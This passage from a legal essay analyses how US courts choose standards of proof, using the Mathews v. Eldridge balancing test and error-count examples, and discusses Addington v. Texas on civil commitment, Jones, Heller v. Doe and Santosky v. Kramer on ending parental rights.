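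Powell gave none of these figures much weight. Claimants could add evidence at every stage, and in 30% to 40% of appeals a doctor examined them again. A reversal might therefore reflect new evidence rather than a mistake by the first official.

Reversal rates have another limitation that matters when a court chooses a standard of proof. A worker who has recovered but still receives payments has no reason to appeal, so reversals do not show how often officials err in the claimant's favour. They also leave out people who wrongly lost their payments and gave up.

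The third factor covered the cost of extra hearings and of paying ineligible people until their hearings took place. Powell expected most recipients to demand a hearing if payments continued until the decision, and he doubted that the government would recover much of what it overpaid. The parties' cost estimates differed widely, and he adopted none of them, saying only that the cost "would not be insubstantial". He also warned that the money might come from other, deserving recipients, because funds for social programmes are limited. He gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who had designed the procedures.

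Eldridge lost six to two. The majority thought his interest was real but less pressing than a welfare recipient's, that a hearing before the cutoff would correct few mistakes, and that providing one to everybody would be expensive.

### From adding a hearing to raising the standard

Powell did not express his test as a formula, but it can be roughly summarised as one. Suppose a wrongful deprivation does harm *V*, an extra procedure lowers its probability by *d*, and the procedure costs *C* per case. Due process then requires the procedure if

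$$V \times d > C.$$

This balancing works reasonably well for a hearing or a lawyer, which costs money and improves the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court used the three factors this way in *Lassiter v. Department of Social Services* (1981) to decide whether states must provide lawyers for poor parents who might lose their parental rights. Falk's *Why Not Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* describes how the justices applied the same test a year later, in *Santosky v. Kramer*, to decide how strong the state's proof against parents must be. The *Santosky* majority did not see this as new, and cited *Addington*, on civil commitment, as an earlier case in which the Court had used the *Mathews* factors to choose a standard of proof.

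But a standard of proof differs from a safeguard such as a hearing. A hearing can reduce both wrongful grants and wrongful refusals, whereas a higher standard adds no information and mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Santosky*, partly allowed for this when he reworded the second factor. He considered whether the preponderance standard "fairly allocates" the risk of error between the state and the parents, which concerns who bears the risk as well as how large it is. Later in the opinion, however, he wrote that a stricter standard "would reduce factual error" without costing the state much.

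To see when that is true, suppose a state files 1,000 petitions. The evidence makes the state's claim 40% likely in 200 of them, 60% likely in 300 and 90% likely in 500, and judges assess these probabilities correctly.

If judges grant every petition that is more than 50% likely to be true, they grant 800. Of the 300 that are 60% likely, 120 are false, and of the 500 that are 90% likely, 50 are false, so 170 grants are wrongful. The judges refuse the other 200 petitions, of which 80 are true, so they make 250 mistakes in all.

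If the threshold rises to 75%, judges grant only the 500 strongest petitions, and wrongful grants fall to 50. But they refuse all 300 middle petitions, including 180 true ones, so wrongful refusals rise from 80 to 260 and total errors rise to 310.

Suppose instead that the threshold stays at 50% but hearings produce new evidence in the 500 weaker cases. Of the 300 claims that looked 60% likely, half now look 90% likely and half 30%. Of the 200 that looked 40% likely, half now look 70% likely and half 10%. There are now 95 wrongful grants and 55 wrongful refusals.

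| | Wrongful grants | Wrongful refusals | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 50% | 170 | 80 | 250 |
| Threshold of 75% | 50 | 260 | 310 |
| Threshold of 50%, with hearings | 95 | 55 | 150 |

Blackmun's sentence is therefore true of wrongful terminations of parental rights, the only errors that *Mathews* mentions in its second factor, but it isn't true of errors in total. Raising the standard prevents 120 wrongful grants and causes 180 additional wrongful refusals. With a cost ratio of *r*, the higher standard pays only if

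$$120\,r > 180, \quad \text{that is, if } r > 1.5.$$

The general point was familiar long before *Santosky*. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow 2012) quotes V. C. Ball, who in 1961 described a higher civil standard as one intended to "increase the total number of mistakes" and change their mix. Justice William Rehnquist was more careful about this in his *Santosky* dissent than Blackmun was for the majority. He wrote that errors affect more than one interest, and that courts try to minimise the errors that harm the interests they consider most important.

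Blackmun might still have been right about total errors if judges tended to overrate the state's evidence, as he suspected they did. Suppose only 40% of the 300 claims that judges consider 60% likely are true. Refusing them all would then produce 120 errors, compared with 180 from granting them all, so raising the threshold to 75% would lower total errors from 310 to 250. This is a good reason for a higher standard, but it requires evidence that judges are biased in that direction, and the seriousness of losing a child is not evidence of that.

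The two kinds of safeguard also have different drawbacks. Blackmun found the third factor easy to satisfy because 35 states already required more than a preponderance, with no apparent effect on the speed, form or cost of their hearings. But most of the harm from a higher standard comes from additional wrongful refusals, which do not appear in any court's budget, so a judge who looked only at expenses would find nearly every increase in the standard worthwhile. The third factor can include these refusals, since it covers the function that the government is performing, and Blackmun did compare the harm of the two errors elsewhere in his opinion.

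*Lassiter* shows how a concern with expense can distort the choice between safeguards. By five votes to four, the Court declined to require an appointed lawyer for every poor parent, and a year later it required stronger proof against all of them. A higher standard of proof costs little, partly because it doesn't bring out any new facts. Lawyers are expensive, but they may uncover facts that prevent both kinds of error.

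### Values and missing data

In the year of the decision, Mashaw objected in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* that the test emphasised technique over value. He wanted the Court to consider systematically the different theories of value that the due process clause reflects.

The opinion gives him some support. Powell ranked Eldridge's hardship below a welfare recipient's and said that hearings would be expensive, but he did not explain how much hardship a given saving could justify. Comparing Eldridge with a welfare recipient shows who needs a hearing more, but not whether Eldridge's need is great enough. The problem is worse for standards of proof, because the choice of standard depends almost entirely on how bad the two errors are. In the batch of 1,000 petitions, a judge can calculate that the break-even ratio is 1.5, but not whether wrongly ending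 a family is more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly keeping a child in foster care.

Justice Harlan's account in *Winship* provides part of an answer, since it at least identifies what judges must compare. Any method would also require a moral judgment, and judges who use a list of factors must say which interests they are weighing. In *Santosky*, Blackmun and Rehnquist both compared the harm of the two errors and reached opposite results. Readers can see exactly where they disagreed, but Mashaw is right that the test did not help settle the disagreement.

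The test also requires facts that courts seldom have. Powell had reversal rates ranging from 3.3% to 58.6% and no cost estimate he trusted. The facts can also change after a decision. *Adaptable Due Process* points out that many of the safeguards agencies adopted after *Goldberg* and *Mathews* were virtually unchanged decades later, although the programmes had changed greatly. A 1996 federal law, for example, gave officials strong new incentives to remove people from welfare, and its work requirements meant that more recipients had jobs. A procedure that was constitutional because of a balance of facts should be reconsidered when those facts change.

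To set a standard of proof, a court would ideally know how many cases fall at each level of probability and how many of the claims at each level are true. No court has this information. Nobody can follow every refused petition to learn whether it should have succeeded, and ending parental rights removes most chances to find out what the parents would have done.

Courts can sometimes choose between the standards without data on the mixture of cases. Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% changes the outcome only for claims whose probability falls between those levels, which correspond to *r* values of 1 and 3 under the cost-ratio formula. So for any mixture, the higher standard is better if a wrongful grant is more than three times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and worse if a wrongful grant is the less harmful error. The mixture matters only when *r* is between 1 and 3. This reasoning assumes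 that judges assess probabilities correctly. When they overrated the state's evidence in the earlier example, the higher standard was worthwhile even at a ratio of 0.7.

### Dignity and equality

Much of the case for fair procedure has nothing to do with error rates. *Procedural Due Process of Law, Civil*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a government employee who is guilty of misconduct. The government still may not suddenly and finally dismiss him without a hearing. He is entitled to hear the charge and answer it, even though the hearing would not change the correct result.

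Powell's factors do not include this interest. It is a better argument for hearings than for higher standards of proof, because a higher standard gives nobody a chance to speak. The nearest equivalent for standards of proof is the symbolic value Chief Justice Burger saw in them. Locking someone up on evidence that barely favours it may show him too little respect, even if a rule allowing this minimises mistakes overall.

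Equality is also missing from the list, although *Giving Substance to Process* argues that due process has always included it along with fairness. Equality does not clearly favour either standard. A preponderance standard treats the two parties almost identically, so equality between them is a reason not to raise the standard. But if mistakes fall mainly on people who cannot afford a defence, treating the parties alike can produce very unequal results.

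Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) describe American civil courts in which many people have no lawyer, the two sides differ sharply in strength, and, in their view, errors are frequent enough to be unconstitutional. They argue that due process should cover how courts investigate and manage cases, as well as the opportunities open to litigants who can use them. On their account, a right to a *Goldberg* hearing could be of little use to someone who does not know how to challenge a medical report.

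A higher standard of proof protects such a person even if he doesn't ask for it. But the judge can apply it only to the evidence presented. If the state calls three witnesses and an unrepresented parent calls none, a false claim may look 90% likely and succeed under either threshold. A judge who looked for the missing evidence would help the parent more than a higher standard would.

### Effects on behaviour before a case begins

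Comparing 250 errors with 310 assumes the same 1,000 petitions would come to court under either standard. Kaplow argues this assumption is usually wrong. People may behave differently depending on how hard they know a violation is to prove, and so may the officials who bring the cases.

Most of Kaplow's article concerns penalties for past conduct, where a higher standard of proof weakens deterrence because people who do harm are less likely to be penalized. It also makes people less afraid of being penalized by mistake, so they are less likely to give up useful activities. Doctors may treat riskier patients, for instance, and companies may compete more aggressively. Kaplow thinks the best standard depends on the size of these two effects, which have little to do with whether the defendant is more than 50% likely to be liable.

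A higher standard might even lead to more mistaken penalties. Suppose investigators bring 1,000 innocent people before a tribunal each year, and the tribunal penalizes 10% of them. A stricter standard lowers that share to 8%, but it also encourages more offences, which lead to more investigations. Investigators now bring in 1,500 innocent people, and the tribunal penalizes 120 of them instead of 100. Kaplow considers such an effect plausible, though far from certain.

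Officials may also respond to a stricter standard. An agency that wants a high success rate might bring fewer cases and investigate each one more thoroughly. It would drop some cases after finding evidence of innocence, so mistaken penalties could fall by more than a simple count would show. In the batch of petitions, some of the 300 claims that were 60% likely would become stronger, and others would never reach court. The higher standard would then improve the evidence, as a hearing does.

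Kaplow distinguishes penalties from decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a driver or a nuclear power plant, approve a merger or commit someone to a hospital. Most of the good or harm from these decisions comes from allowing or preventing the conduct itself, so counting and weighing errors is much more appropriate for them than for penalties.

Suppose a tribunal prohibits an activity when the evidence that it is harmful reaches level *x*. Let *H* and *B* be the numbers of harmful and harmless applicants, and let *f* be the chance that an applicant of each type produces evidence right at that level. A harmful activity does social harm *s* and gives its owner a benefit *v*<sub>H</sub>, and a harmless one gives a benefit *v*<sub>B</sub>. Kaplow's best threshold is the level at which

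$$H f_H(x)\,(s - v_H) = B f_B(x)\,v_B.$$

The left side is the gain from prohibiting slightly more of the harmful activities, and the right side is the loss from prohibiting slightly more of the harmless ones. A preponderance rule sets the threshold where *H f*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) = *B f*<sub>B</sub>(*x*), so that an applicant at the threshold is equally likely to be of either type. If clear and convincing evidence of harm means a 75% probability, as Kaplow says some people loosely assume, the right side of that equation becomes 3*B f*<sub>B</sub>(*x*). Both rules fix a probability regardless of how large the harms and benefits are.

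Kaplow gives the example of a driving test, in which an examiner should be surer that an applicant is safe before letting him drive hazardous cargo than before giving him an ordinary licence. If the net harm from licensing an unsafe driver is nine times the benefit from licensing a safe one, the examiner should refuse any applicant with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. This is Kaplan's formula with *r* equal to 9 and "the driver is safe" as the claim.

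Many decisions both regulate future conduct and influence what people do beforehand. Taking away a drunk driver's licence keeps him off the road and also warns other drivers. Kaplow would add the two effects together. He mentions disability payments as a related case, since people may act differently if they know they can get them. Powell considered one such effect when he predicted that most recipients would ask for a hearing if their payments continued in the meantime, and he counted it under the third factor. Judges applying the *Mathews* test can therefore take some account of behaviour that they can predict.

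A court that enforces an individual's constitutional rights also has a reason not to adopt Kaplow's approach in full. He aims to maximise the welfare of society as a whole, and a low standard of proof might do that by deterring other people's misconduct. But deterring others is a weak justification for a low standard when it causes a harmless person to lose his liberty. Civil commitment largely avoids this conflict because its purpose is to treat or restrain the patient, not to deter others.

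## Civil commitment: Addington v. Texas

In civil commitment, a court orders a person into a mental hospital without convicting him of a crime. American states do this under two powers. The *parens patriae* power (Latin for "parent of the country") allows a state to care for people who cannot care for themselves, and the police power allows it to protect the public from dangerous people. In *Addington v. Texas*, the U.S. Supreme Court decided how strongly a state must prove its case before using either power to hold someone indefinitely.

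### Frank Addington's case

Between 1969 and 1975, Texas committed Frank Addington to mental hospitals seven times temporarily and three times indefinitely. In December 1975 police arrested him for threatening his mother, who then petitioned for another indefinite commitment. The Texas Supreme Court explained in *State v. Turner* (1977) that the state reserved indefinite commitment for people who had recently spent at least 60 days in a hospital under a temporary order. Texas gave them a lawyer and a jury.

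Addington's trial lasted six days. The state's witnesses described serious delusions, repeated threats against his parents, assaults in hospital and heavy damage to property. He did not dispute this evidence and conceded that he was mentally ill, but he denied that there was a substantial basis for calling him probably dangerous. Two psychiatrists testified that he was, and that he needed a closed ward because he had refused outpatient treatment and escaped from hospitals several times. The jury found for the state. According to the transcript of the later oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court, *Frank O'Neal Addington v. The State of Texas* (1978), he had by then spent almost three years behind locked doors and received 22 electroshock treatments.

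The Texas courts disagreed about the standard. The trial judge required "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence". The intermediate appeals court, in *Addington v. State*, thought the jury should have applied the criminal standard, adopting the reasoning of another Texas court in a nearly identical case. The Texas Supreme Court held in *Turner* that a preponderance was enough. It doubted that the state could prove a prediction beyond a reasonable doubt, and noted that patients had a right to treatment, periodic review and release once they were no longer dangerous. It also thought Texas procedure did not allow a middle standard. It then reinstated Addington's commitment, reasoning that the trial judge's mistake had only helped him.

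In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the preponderance standard for civil commitment but declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Seven justices joined Chief Justice Burger's opinion, and Justice Powell took no part. When the case returned to Texas, the Texas Supreme Court adopted clear and convincing evidence in *State v. Addington* (1979), defining it as proof that produces "a firm belief or conviction". The court upheld the commitment because the jury had applied a stricter instruction.

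### Why a preponderance is too little

Burger began with what a patient stands to lose. Commitment for any purpose takes away his liberty, and a finding that he is ill and probably dangerous can change how people treat him for years. Addington's lawyer, Martha Boston, gave the example of a former patient who has to explain a three-year gap in his employment history.

Burger then considered whether a low standard served Texas's interests. The state had good reasons to treat people who could not look after themselves and to protect others from harm. Under its own law, however, it had no interest in confining anyone who was not ill or not dangerous. A preponderance standard might lead to more commitments of such people, so he thought it unclear whether the standard helped the state at all.

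Burger also worried that a jury might commit a person because of a few episodes of odd behavior, when everybody sometimes behaves in ways that others could take for symptoms of a disorder. A higher standard would impress on jurors how serious the decision was. He concluded that an individual should not bear an equal share of the risk of error when his possible injury is "significantly greater than any possible harm to the state".

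Burger's point about the state's interests leaves out that a lower standard also leads to more commitments of people who really are ill and dangerous, which Texas did have an interest in. The argument therefore depends on the claim that a wrongful commitment does much more harm than a wrongful release. That claim is easier to accept for a healthy eccentric, who loses his freedom and gets nothing in return, than for someone like Addington, who admitted he was ill and disputed only that he was dangerous. A commentary on the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site, also titled *Addington v. Texas*, observes that Burger valued liberty differently for the healthy and the ill, because an ill person might benefit even from a mistaken commitment.

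### Why the criminal standard is not required

Boston argued that *Winship* settled the matter, because the Court had required proof beyond a reasonable doubt there even though the state had good intentions towards delinquent boys too. Burger answered that a delinquency hearing, like a criminal trial, decides whether the accused committed a crime, whereas Texas confined patients only to treat them. He also wanted to reserve the criminal standard for criminal cases, where he thought it contributed to the law's moral force.

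A locked ward is just as unpleasant for someone who should not be there when the state's purpose is treatment. In *Clear but Unconvincing* (*Trento Student Law Review*, 2021), Rein compares committed patients with prisoners. Staff tell patients when to eat and where to sleep, and doctors may give them drugs with severe side effects. Under the cost-ratio formula, the harm of wrongly committing someone depends on what happens to that person, not on the state's motive. The purpose of treatment matters because it affects the harm of wrongly refusing to commit someone.

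Burger wrote that a seriously ill person who goes untreated is "neither wholly at liberty nor free of stigma", so releasing him may harm him as well as the public. Joel Klein, who represented the American Psychiatric Association, told the justices that a guilty man who is acquitted gets a windfall, while a very sick man who is released does not. Boston objected that Klein was assuming the patient was ill, which was what the hearing had to decide. But judging how bad a wrongful refusal to commit would be requires assuming that the person is ill and dangerous, which is a separate question from how likely that is. Klein had given a sound reason to weigh wrongful commitment less heavily against wrongful release than criminal trials weigh wrongful conviction against wrongful acquittal, provided that hospitals help the people they hold. Rein doubts that they reliably do. She cites an estimate that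 almost one in ten patients in mental health facilities experiences sexual coercion, misconduct or assault there.

Burger expected doctors, relatives and friends to notice mistaken commitments and have them corrected. Texas required an examination every six months, but a patient could petition for re-examination himself only after a year, and then only once every two years. The hospital's doctors could release him sooner, but they would rely on the same kind of psychiatric judgment that Burger considered fallible. If psychiatrists exaggerate danger at trial, they may exaggerate it again six months later, and a patient on a locked ward has few chances to show that he would be safe outside.

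Courts can later correct a wrongful release as well as a wrongful commitment. If a court wrongly releases someone and his condition worsens, the state can file another petition. James Hury, the lawyer for Texas, acknowledged that the state could keep trying, and said that it had committed Addington temporarily some eight times. The chance to correct mistakes reduces the harm of both errors and may leave the ratio between the two harms much the same, unless the person released kills himself or somebody else first. That chance does distinguish commitment from decisions that courts can rarely undo, such as ending parental rights.

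### Whether the state must be able to meet the standard

Burger's remaining argument was that a state might not be able to meet the criminal standard with psychiatric evidence. He wrote that a criminal trial deals with "specific, knowable facts", whereas a commitment hearing depends on what the facts mean, which psychiatrists judge partly from impressions. If experts hesitate to call anything certain, jurors who rely on them may have to reject commitment for many people who badly need care. He added that even the criminal standard is a compromise with what can be proved, because a guarantee against convicting the innocent would require proof beyond all doubt.

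By 1979 several states already required proof beyond a reasonable doubt for commitment, a standard Burger doubted could be met. He listed eight that required it by statute, along with court decisions from Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Hampshire and the District of Columbia. When a justice asked Hury whether it could be done, he replied, "It is being done." The California Supreme Court had rejected a preponderance standard for the indefinite confinement of "mentally disordered sex offenders" and required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, reasoning that proof should be proportionate to the gravity of a mistake.

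Texas itself required the criminal standard for some predictions. Before a jury could impose a death sentence, it had to find beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant would probably commit further violence. A 1977 statute set the same standard for committing people with intellectual disabilities, and the state had to prove that they posed a substantial risk of injury or couldn't meet their most basic needs. Boston cited both laws to show that the state could ask jurors for near-certainty about the future, though the laws don't prove that jurors could reach it reliably.

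Massachusetts provides the longest test of requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt for civil commitment. Laura Hagberg was 70 when she entered Worcester State Hospital in 1975, disoriented and unable to look after herself. By the time of her hearing she had improved and could have moved to a nursing home, had one been available. A judge found clear and convincing proof and committed her for up to six months. In *Superintendent of Worcester State Hospital v. Hagberg*, Justice Braucher (1978) held for the state's highest court that the judge should have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because she stood to lose her freedom and be labeled mentally ill. Braucher also doubted the use of three standards "when two seem quite enough". He cited eight decisions that questioned whether the state could produce such proof, and dismissed them all in one sentence as unpersuasive, without giving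 reasons. Massachusetts did go on committing people after the ruling. A practice manual, MCLE's *CPCS Mental Health Proceedings in Massachusetts* (2020), still gives the criminal standard as the general rule, with exceptions that include commitments for observation.

Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Civil practice* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Massachusetts Appeals Court vacated a 2020 order committing a man known as C.B. to Bridgewater State Hospital, which holds patients under strict security. The hospital's expert had described delusions, suspicion and persecutory thinking, but her only basis for predicting violence was that prosecutors had charged him with violent crimes. A charge requires only probable cause, so the judges held that it could not prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had done what it alleged. They required some evidence of violence or of a risk of it, not certainty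 about his future. The hospital might well have lost under the clear and convincing standard too. The decision came nearly six years after the order, which shows how slowly an appeal can correct a mistaken commitment.

Burger also overstated how hard the state's task was. He asked whether a state could ever prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a person was mentally ill and "likely to be dangerous". But the state had to prove only that danger was likely. As with the imagined one-in-four statute, a judge can be almost certain of the risk without being certain that the person will harm anyone. Klein conceded that Texas could have proved Addington's past threats and acts by the criminal standard, but he thought it could not have proved how severe Addington's illness was or how he would deteriorate without treatment.

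Suppose, though, that Burger was right about the evidence, and that the best psychiatric testimony never makes the state's claim more than 80% likely. A 90% standard would then end commitment altogether. If a wrongful commitment is nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the formula supports that result, because confining people does more harm than good even in the strongest cases. If it is only three times as bad, the threshold should be 75%, and the strongest cases should succeed. The threshold depends only on the relative harm of the two errors, so it would still be 75% if psychiatrists could prove their claims to 99%.

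The difficulty of meeting a standard is therefore not an independent reason to lower it. Burger's concern for patients "desperately in need" of care is a reason to think that wrongful refusals are very harmful, which he had already argued. Someone who believes that wrongful commitment is nine times as bad as wrongful refusal should respond to weak psychiatric evidence by confining fewer people. But if a proposed standard would close an institution that almost everyone considers worthwhile, whoever proposed it may have misjudged how the two errors compare.

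Weak evidence can be an argument for a higher standard. During the oral argument, a justice mentioned a brief claiming that psychiatrists exaggerate danger to be on the safe side, so that a low standard would confine many people who should be free. Hury replied only that the opposite argument was just as valid. In *Turner v. State* (1976), the Court of Appeals of Texas called what the state had to prove "nebulous and speculative" and thought this demanded more caution. The intermediate court in Addington's case had followed that reasoning. As with invented stories about deeds, unreliable evidence justifies a higher standard only if jurors fail to allow for the unreliability themselves.

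Rein writes that insufficient evidence is "a reason to improve assessment", not to lower the burden. She suggests more use of formal risk scales, and laws that require several experts to agree before anyone is committed. She is right that a court should not treat the present state of psychiatry as permanent, since a standard that today's experts can easily meet gives them little reason to do better. But judges have to decide current cases while the research continues. Rein does not compare assessments in states that have used the criminal standard for decades with those elsewhere, which would be the natural way to test her prediction. She also points out that criminal juries apply the reasonable-doubt standard to doubtful science such as bite-mark analysis. This weakens Burger's contrast between knowable facts and expert impressions, though the use of bite-mark evidence is a poor model for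 commitment hearings.

A strict standard can also change what the state tries to prove. Klein warned that commitment hearings would focus on past violence, because witnesses can establish it, and that gravely ill people who had never hurt anyone would go without help. Wisconsin already combined proof beyond a reasonable doubt with a requirement of past dangerous acts. Boston answered that relatives and neighbours could testify to severe self-neglect as easily as to violence.

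Boston had more trouble with a hypothetical statute. Suppose a state has to prove mental illness, a past act of violence and benefit to the patient, all beyond a reasonable doubt. The legislature then adds a fourth requirement, a prediction of danger, which the state may prove by clear and convincing evidence. The amendment makes commitment harder, yet under Boston's rule it would make the statute unconstitutional. She accepted this because she thought every element that leads to total confinement needed the highest proof. The example is a good reason to prefer Burger's approach, in which the Constitution sets a minimum and states are free to combine standards and requirements above it.

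### How well clinicians predict violence

Klein told the justices that psychiatrists' predictions of physical violence had "very low reliability" over five or ten years but reasonably high reliability in the short term. Five years later, dissenting in a case about an insanity acquittal, Justice Brennan wrote that research showed even the best attempts to identify dangerous people had been wrong about two-thirds of the time, almost always by predicting violence that did not occur.

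Clinicians have since supplemented their own judgment with structured questionnaires and scoring systems. In 2012 Seena Fazel and colleagues combined studies of such tools covering nearly 25,000 people. In the median study of violence, 41% of those rated at moderate or high risk later committed a violent offense, compared with about 9% of those rated at low risk. The tools are much better for identifying people who are safe to release than those who will do harm. Many of the people studied were offenders, so the figures may not apply exactly to patients at commitment hearings. Some predictions of violence also fail because treatment or supervision prevents it.

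These figures matter more for what a state must prove than for the standard of proof. If the state had to prove that a patient would commit violence, a 41% chance would not meet even the preponderance standard. But if it had to prove only a substantial risk of violence, and a judge considered 41% substantial, well-supported evidence of that risk might meet even the criminal standard. Two states with the same standard of proof could therefore confine very different numbers of people.

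### Insanity acquittals and *Jones*

In 1975, Michael Jones tried to steal a jacket from a department store in Washington, D.C., an offense with a maximum sentence of one year. A hospital psychologist diagnosed paranoid schizophrenia, the government did not contest his insanity plea, and the court sent him to a mental hospital. At a hearing about ten weeks later, a psychologist testified that his illness was still active and made him dangerous, and the court kept him there. After more than a year in the hospital, he demanded either release or an ordinary commitment hearing that required clear and convincing proof.

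In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four against Jones. District of Columbia law required a defendant to prove insanity only by a preponderance of the evidence. Powell, for the majority, held that this finding was enough to confine Jones indefinitely, until he recovered or ceased to be dangerous. Powell reasoned that a mistake was less likely because Jones had raised the defence himself. The verdict also established that Jones had committed a crime, so he was not being confined for the harmless eccentricity that had worried Burger. Finally, commitment added little to the stigma of the verdict.

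Only the stigma point concerns how harmful a mistake would be. Powell's other reasons suggest that the evidence of illness and danger is strong in cases like this, which would make it easier for the government to meet the clear and convincing standard and give it less need of a lower one. Brennan added that an insanity verdict concerns one past moment, while commitment depends on a person's present condition and future behaviour. The state had to meet the higher standard to commit Addington, even though his jury had heard about a series of assaults and threats, while Jones, who had attempted one nonviolent theft, could be committed under the lower one.

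The preponderance standard had also served a different purpose at the criminal trial, where a low standard for the insanity defence protects a defendant from punishment for something his illness made him do. The government then used the same finding to commit the defendant, and a low standard for commitment exposes him to the risk of being confined by mistake. In civil suits, as *Grogan* showed, a finding made on a preponderance generally does not settle an issue in a later case that requires stronger proof.

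Powell replied that if the Court required clear and convincing proof, legislatures would probably make defendants prove insanity by that standard, and fewer ill people could use the defence. He added that a new commitment hearing for every acquitted defendant would repeat much of the criminal trial. The prediction about legislatures is plausible. But the District already held a hearing within 50 days of commitment, and it could have made the government prove present illness and danger there without reexamining what Jones had done.

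### Different standards for different conditions

Kentucky required proof beyond a reasonable doubt to commit a person with a mental illness, but only clear and convincing evidence to commit someone with an intellectual disability. Both rules met the minimum set in *Addington*. People with intellectual disabilities argued that the difference denied them equal protection. In *Heller v. Doe*, Justice Kennedy (1993) wrote for five justices who upheld the distinction, asking only whether the legislature could have had a rational basis for it.

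Kennedy thought a state could set a higher standard of proof for committing people with mental illness than for committing people with intellectual disability. Intellectual disability appears before adulthood and is usually easier to diagnose than mental illness, which may come on suddenly. A higher standard for mental illness could therefore offset the greater risk of a mistaken diagnosis. Burger had reasoned the opposite way, that hard diagnoses call for a standard the state can meet. Justice David Souter pointed this out in dissent and argued that if difficulty of proof affected the standard at all, it should lower the standard for mental illness, where proof is harder, and could not justify a lower standard where proof is easy. Justice O'Connor (1993), in her separate opinion in *Heller v. Doe*, agreed that the difference was irrational. In 1977, Texas did the reverse, applying the criminal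 standard to intellectual disability and a lower one to mental illness.

Kennedy's better argument was that treatment for mental illness was more invasive, since it often involved powerful drugs. If that is true, a wrongful commitment does more harm to someone misdiagnosed as mentally ill, which justifies a higher standard. Souter disputed this, noting that institutions also gave such drugs to people with intellectual disabilities.

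### The executive order of July 2025

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ending Crime and Disorder on America's Streets*, that calls for greater use of civil commitment. It covers people with mental illness who pose a risk to themselves or the public, and those who live on the streets and cannot care for themselves. The order directs the attorney general to seek to overturn court precedents and end court-supervised settlements that impede such commitments. It also offers to help states adopt more flexible commitment rules.

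An executive order cannot lower the standard of proof that *Addington* requires, because the Supreme Court based it on the Constitution. States that respond to the order can more readily expand the grounds for commitment to include self-neglect as well as violence. Self-neglect is also easier to prove, because witnesses can describe a person who goes without food or sleeps outside in freezing weather, and nobody has to predict an attack. The main constitutional limit on such a change is *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), in which the Court held that a state may not confine a mentally ill person merely to treat him if he is unlikely to harm himself or anyone else.

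## Ending parental rights: Santosky v. Kramer

In 1982, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Santosky v. Kramer*, by five votes to four, that the Constitution requires at least clear and convincing evidence before a state can end a parent's rights in a child. Until then, New York had required only a preponderance of the evidence. A termination order there permanently ended parents' custody and any right to visit or communicate with the child. Parents had almost no chance of getting a later judge to undo the order, whereas a wrongly committed patient can ask for release and a later judge can grant it.

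### The Santosky family

According to Justice Blackmun's majority opinion, officials in Ulster County took Tina Santosky from her parents, John and Annie, in November 1973 after "incidents reflecting parental neglect". About ten months later they took her brother John. Annie gave birth to a third child, Jed, the same day, and the county moved him to a foster home when he was three days old. In 1978 the county asked the Family Court to end the parents' rights to all three children. The judge accepted that the Santoskys had kept in touch with their children but found the visits "at best superficial". He concluded that they could not plan for the children's future even with public help. Blackmun also noted that the county had tried to end their rights in 1976 and lost, and that it had left two younger children at home with them.

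In Justice Rehnquist's account, Tina, aged two, had a broken thigh bone in a homemade splint and bruises on her arms, forehead and spine. John, not yet one, was malnourished and had blisters on his hand and pin pricks on his back. The county had once returned Tina to her parents on a trial basis, and a supervisor testified that the attempt "totally blew up". Between 1976 and 1979 the county spent more than $15,000 on counselling, psychiatric treatment, job training and home visits by a nurse. The parents ignored some of this help and used the rest sporadically. The judge who ended their rights in 1979 had turned down the county's request in 1976 because he still hoped they would improve.

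Blackmun declined to treat such findings as the facts of the case, since some were not in the record and the judge had found them only more likely true than not. Readers of his opinion picture a poor family that a court may have destroyed by mistake, while readers of Rehnquist's dissent picture children whom a court might send back to be hurt. But the standard had to suit many families besides this one. Lawyers told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument that New York received about 70,000 reports of maltreatment a year, which led to roughly 7,000 proceedings to remove children and 1,200 to end parental rights.

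### Unfitness first, then the child's best interests

New York divided a termination case into two hearings. At the first, the state had to prove "permanent neglect". This meant that the child had been in an agency's care for more than a year, that the agency had made diligent efforts to strengthen the family, and that the parents had persistently failed to keep in contact or plan for the child's future, although they were able to. At the second, the judge considered only what would be best for the child, and could end the parents' rights, suspend judgment for a year or dismiss the petition.

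The higher standard applies to the first hearing, which is all that Martin Guggenheim, the Santoskys' lawyer, asked for. He wanted convincing proof of what the parents and the agency had done or failed to do, but he did not ask the justices to apply the same standard to whether those facts were sufficient.

A termination can therefore be less certain than the phrase "clear and convincing" suggests. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that the parents neglected the child and, assuming they did, 60% sure that termination is best for the child. The chance that both conclusions are right is only 48%. The second hearing relies largely on forecasts, so a strict standard might be hard to apply there. But the first hearing stops a judge from comparing a struggling family with comfortable foster parents until the state has proved neglect. Blackmun doubted that a state could constitutionally end a parent's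 rights without showing unfitness, merely because the child would be better off elsewhere.

### The three *Mathews* factors

The private interest was "commanding", in a word that Blackmun took from *Lassiter*. The state wanted to end a fundamental liberty, not just restrict it, and a finding of unfitness also brands the parents. (Creating the legal tie is another matter: in *Rivera v. Minnich*, five years later, the Court accepted a preponderance for establishing paternity.)

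Blackmun first argued that the vagueness of the statute increased the risk of error. A judge could disregard visits he thought showed too little affection, or reject a parent's plan as unrealistic. Many of the parents were poor, uneducated or from minority groups, which left them exposed to prejudice. The state could spend as much as it liked on a case, and its main witnesses were the caseworkers who had investigated the family. Because it already had the child, it could even influence the events it later relied on. The Santoskys claimed, for example, that the county had sought orders barring their visits, even though failure to visit was one of the grounds for termination. Finally, the state could try again whenever it lost, as it had done in this case.

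Rehnquist thought this cast the state, without evidence, as a "wealthy and powerful bully." New York gave poor parents a lawyer and access to the public records on their family. He saw no sign of class prejudice in the judge's decision. He also thought the state had to be able to return to court because family problems change.

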